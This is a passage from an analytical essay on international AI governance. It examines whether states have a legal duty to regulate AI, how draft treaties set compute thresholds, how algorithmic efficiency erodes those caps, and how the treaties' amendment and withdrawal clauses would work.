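The other part is precaution. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argue that the possible harm is so great that states must not wait for certainty. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law rather than as custom, so they do not have to prove consistent state practice. They argue that this principle, combined with the right to life in human rights treaties, gives states a positive duty to regulate AI.

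Each step of the argument can be disputed. The duty to prevent harm grew out of disputes about smoke, rivers and explosives, and the Commission limited its 2001 articles to harm through "physical consequences". The articles would cover the release of a virus designed with AI, but it is much less clear that they would cover a wave of fraud or a stolen database.

The legal status of the precautionary principle is also unsettled, and Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate its exact scope. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle was part of general international law. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea found only a trend towards accepting it as customary law. Even if it is law, it does not specify whether a government should test AI models, license them or halt their development. Delay can also lead to deaths, for instance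 if it holds back new medicines, so either side in many disputes could appeal to precaution.

The human rights step has gaps for China and the United States, the two countries where it matters most. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it but denies that it applies to conduct outside American territory, and an AI disaster could have victims anywhere.

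Finally, governments do not behave as if they had such a duty. The United States revoked its 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and few governments protested that this broke international law. States that do regulate AI usually give domestic reasons such as consumer safety or trust in the market. Their laws are therefore weak evidence of *opinio juris*, the sense of legal obligation needed to establish a customary rule.

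The claim of a general duty to regulate AI is therefore weak, but a narrower duty is easier to defend. If a government learns that a model running on its territory is breaking into foreign hospitals' computers, the other state has a serious argument under the *Corfu Channel* rule that the government must take reasonable steps to stop the attack. In that case, the judges held Albania responsible for mines that someone had laid in its waters, because it must have known about them and had warned nobody. A government that received an alert about such an attack through the new American and Chinese channel could no longer say that it had been unaware. Neither government has suggested that the channel should have this effect, and officials who notice it may become more cautious about what they send.

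## Proposed limits on computing power for AI training

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 does not limit the models that either country's companies may train. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would. Most set the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Like the 400-gram line of 1868 or the missile regime's test of payload and range, a compute threshold is a number that inspectors can check. But developers need less compute every year to train an equally capable model, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models. The drafters have therefore added clauses for changing the threshold, and the effect of these clauses depends largely on who controls them.

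### Why the proposals count operations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer a treaty against dangerous AI to limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They consider testing the finished model too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. A developer can, however, calculate the compute for a training run in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, although it is only a regularity in past results.

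Governments can also track the equipment. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A data centre with 100,000 such chips is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption. Other measures are less practical. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Heim and Koessler, who found no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data.

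The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used a higher threshold of 10^26, as does California's SB 53.

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage than it would in a ban. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change, such as an excessive increase made under pressure from industry, if they object within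 a few months.

### A ban and a conditional treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. Their draft would stop anyone from building it until the risks are under control. Article IV sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
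- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without reporting it.

The proposed ban starts at about 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. To enforce it, members would move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so somebody with a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could not easily train a banned model.

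Article VIII would also ban or restrict research that makes general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train, lets developers spread training over many small sites, or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's management and its information security, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. A developer that satisfied the auditors could train a model of any size. If the threshold fell behind the technology, strong models would go unaudited.

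### How quickly a fixed cap goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training is becoming more efficient. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and related it to compute with the formula C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. In this formula, k measures how much additional compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data.

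The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers needed roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given capability.

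Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP today and leave the cap unchanged for three years while efficiency improves sixfold a year. After three years, efficiency would be 216 times higher (6 × 6 × 6), so a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP today. To keep the permitted capability constant, the governments would have to lower the cap to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP by then.

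That is less than half of the draft's monitoring threshold, so a developer could train the model without telling anyone. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could train it in about three and a half days. At this rate, a run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the threshold in about two years and seven months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several other estimates of three- to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, from sixteenfold to sixtyfold, for how fast later developers match a level others have already reached. That speed is close to what matters for a cap, since a developer under a cap would be trying to match existing models. In the LessWrong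 discussion of that post, a critic argued that part of newer models' scores comes from training aimed at the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | What a 10^24 run equals after three years | Cap that keeps capability constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A research ban that works perfectly | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
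| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 7.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 60× | MIRI, highest estimate | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

Ho and colleagues stress that the sixfold figure is uncertain. Their estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold, mainly because the LLaMA generations give different values of k. They also assume that gains are equally large at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, a rate measured on the largest models overstates how quickly a run at 10^24 or 10^21 would improve, and the cap would last longer than the example suggests.

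The rate could also rise or fall. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in compute. On that view, limiting compute would itself slow the efficiency gains. But AI now speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from an investigation by METR that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the cap would fall as far behind in eighteen months as it does in three years in the example.

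The example's largest assumption is that research continues freely, which the ban in Article VIII is meant to prevent. If the ban halved the pace of progress, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to one of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, instead of 2.2 × 10^26. The ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for governments to interview many of them, but a new algorithm may need only a handful of people. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The example therefore mainly shows what would happen to an agreement without a research ban, or with one that many researchers evaded.

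Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that efficiency gains are already undermining compute thresholds. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those that use more than that, so these models appear to fall outside the definition. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match a 10^26 FLOP run in about two years and seven months.

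The day after Kaplan's post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not necessarily the strongest, and that the important question is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. The reply is fair, but nobody knows that amount, and it falls as algorithms improve. A limit on chips would still slow developers down, since Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

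### Compute that a training cap misses

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. After initial training on text, called pre-training, they improve it through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Governments have not negotiated over whether thresholds should count post-training, and researchers disagree about it. Scher and colleagues count it in their draft agreement. They also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on each further training run for models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. The draft does not make clear whether inspectors would add up several post-training runs on the same model.

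In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The draft counts only the operations that adjust a model's parameters, so the computation used to produce the answers would not count. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only approved methods, so inspectors could still refuse such a run, but nobody would check runs below that threshold. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so the sixfold figure does not account for distillation.

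Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models work longer on each question, which uses compute after training. The draft does not cap this compute. Scher and colleagues reasoned that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by running, and that policing their use would need more intrusive inspections. That reasoning is much weaker in late 2026, given Cotra's account of AI speeding up research. The research ban would apply to work done with AI, but inspectors would have to recognise forbidden research among millions of ordinary requests.

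One way to evade a limit might be to change the precision of the arithmetic. Chips can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, so that each operation takes fewer resources but yields less information. Under the draft, inspectors would count both the actual operations and their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, and use the higher figure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies base limits on pre-training loss instead of compute. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls when companies use more compute or better algorithms. Each company would commit not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This limit would not go out of date as quickly as a compute cap, because a more efficient algorithm would also bring a model closer to it. But Kaplan points out that loss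 does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company would also know the loss only once training was under way, whereas inspectors can check compute before a run begins.

### Who can change the number

Article III contains the quickest way to update the draft's thresholds. The Director-General of a technical body can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

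This lets one official respond to a sudden advance within hours, whereas the simplified procedure for listing new chemical weapons takes months. But a new chemical listing takes effect if no government objects, while under Article III either government can restore the old threshold by withholding its approval. The old threshold is the more dangerous one when efficiency improves quickly. A better default would lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to keep it.

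The Director-General could also misuse the emergency power. Article III covers "changes" to a threshold, which includes raising it as well as lowering it, for example if somebody argued that a stronger model was urgently needed to stop a cyberattack. The article does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change after thirty days. Another paragraph lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions, but the draft does not specify whether a veto can take effect during the thirty days. If China vetoed a new limit on the first day, Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether the limit applied. The Council can dismiss the Director-General only by consensus, so one satisfied government could block a dismissal.

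Either government could lower the effective limit without changing the number. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from inspectors of both countries, so if Chinese inspectors refused every request, the ban would in practice begin at 10^22 FLOP for all members. The cap could also rise in practice, because Article IV lets the technical body allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. If the body granted many exceptions, the cap could become nearly meaningless, although either government could veto them.

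Larger changes require an amendment under Article XIV, which takes effect when the Executive Council agrees on it. Other members may suggest amendments and receive an explanation of the Council's proposals, but they have no vote. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it unless the treaty provides otherwise, as this draft does. The United States and China could therefore tighten the rules for everyone else, or loosen them for their own projects, without the agreement of India or France.

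Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because fewer members can act faster. Speed matters because efficiency could increase 216-fold during a three-year delay. But other countries would have little reason to trust a treaty that two rivals could rewrite for them. The Council can admit more members, but each would add another veto. National legislatures might also slow it down. The US Senate is unlikely to let a president and a Chinese leader amend a treaty without its consent, given its resistance to the 1997 update of the ABM Treaty.

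All members would meet at a review conference every three years. The draft does not give these conferences the power to change anything. They could adopt shared interpretations of general phrases such as research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but they could not reinterpret a number such as 10^24. Scher and colleagues accept that three years may be too long. One of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review calls for at least one meeting a year to reconsider the threshold, and Heim and Koessler recommend revising it every couple of months.

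Under Article XIII, the technical body would test models trained within the limits to decide whether the thresholds need revising. This is one of the draft's better ideas, because the tests would show directly how much developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. But they would cover only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, because developers need not report smaller runs. If efficiency kept improving, the most important models would eventually fall below that level and go untested.

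### When to relax the limits

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments should loosen a compute limit once AI development becomes safer. Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements, from the Washington naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none gives specific criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state may leave.

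A good condition for relaxing the limits would reflect the actual risk and make it clear when it had been met, but these aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, and developers could spend the last years before it preparing for a race. The absence of AI accidents is also a poor guide, because good behaviour under strict limits does not show that stronger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

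Tests of safeguards can also mislead. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits after the first result would have been too early.

Under Finke's proposal, the limits would last for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

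Because the limits expire unless the parties agree to extend them, a government that wanted to resume unlimited training could refuse an extension and wait. This makes it much easier to force a harmful change than under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which has unlimited duration. Under that draft, either the United States or China could keep the cap in place by refusing to raise it, even after the danger had passed. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of parties approve the conditions. Fewer governments could then block agreement, but the limits would still expire if that group disagreed.

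If the danger is as great as either author believes, the permanent cap is easier to defend, since the parties can correct excessive caution later but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. Finke worries that governments will not join an agreement they cannot leave, and five years with a possible extension may be the most they would accept.

### Leaving the agreement

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues would let a party withdraw on the same grounds as the ABM Treaty did, but with twelve months' notice instead of six. Unlike the ABM Treaty, it would also require a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. If that state then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

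A small country could hardly leave on those terms. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so no coalition could safely bomb their data centres. Either could therefore demand a higher cap as a condition of staying. Scher and colleagues mention possible remedies, including switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but their draft includes none of them.

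Finke recommends only four months' notice. Finke assumes that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need to respond before the outsider caught up. The longer notice period seems better for the two main powers, because it gives each more time to detect and respond to the other's departure. The shorter period makes sense only if members cannot keep chips from outsiders, and Scher and colleagues propose export controls to do this.

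If there were no capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington naval treaty. That treaty is a weak example because it allowed a party to end it with two years' notice, which Japan gave in 1934. Omitting the clause would still restrict withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no withdrawal clause cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Article 54 always permits an exit if all the parties consent.

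A government without a right to withdraw might rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks the most likely case is that a non-member gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

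Courts have applied these conditions strictly, including in disputes about technical change. In 1973 Iceland argued that new fishing techniques had released it from an agreement with Britain to take fishing disputes to the International Court of Justice. The judges disagreed because the change had not made Iceland's obligation essentially different from the one it had accepted. In the 1997 case about the dam on the Danube, Hungary pointed to advances in environmental knowledge. The court answered that these were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty already had clauses to account for them.

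Most such claims under the draft by Scher and colleagues would fail under the 1997 reasoning, because Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to improve, provide for changes to the thresholds, and plan for countries that stay outside. Efficiency gains also fit Article 62 badly because they make a compute cap less useful but not harder to obey.

The burden would grow only if the Council kept lowering the thresholds as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers could eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that governments might be unable to monitor them. A country that had agreed to inspections of a few data centres could then face demands to inspect homes and offices. That country would have a better argument that its obligations had changed radically, especially if it had no vote on the Council. The United States and China would reply that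 the country had accepted the procedure for changing the thresholds when it joined.
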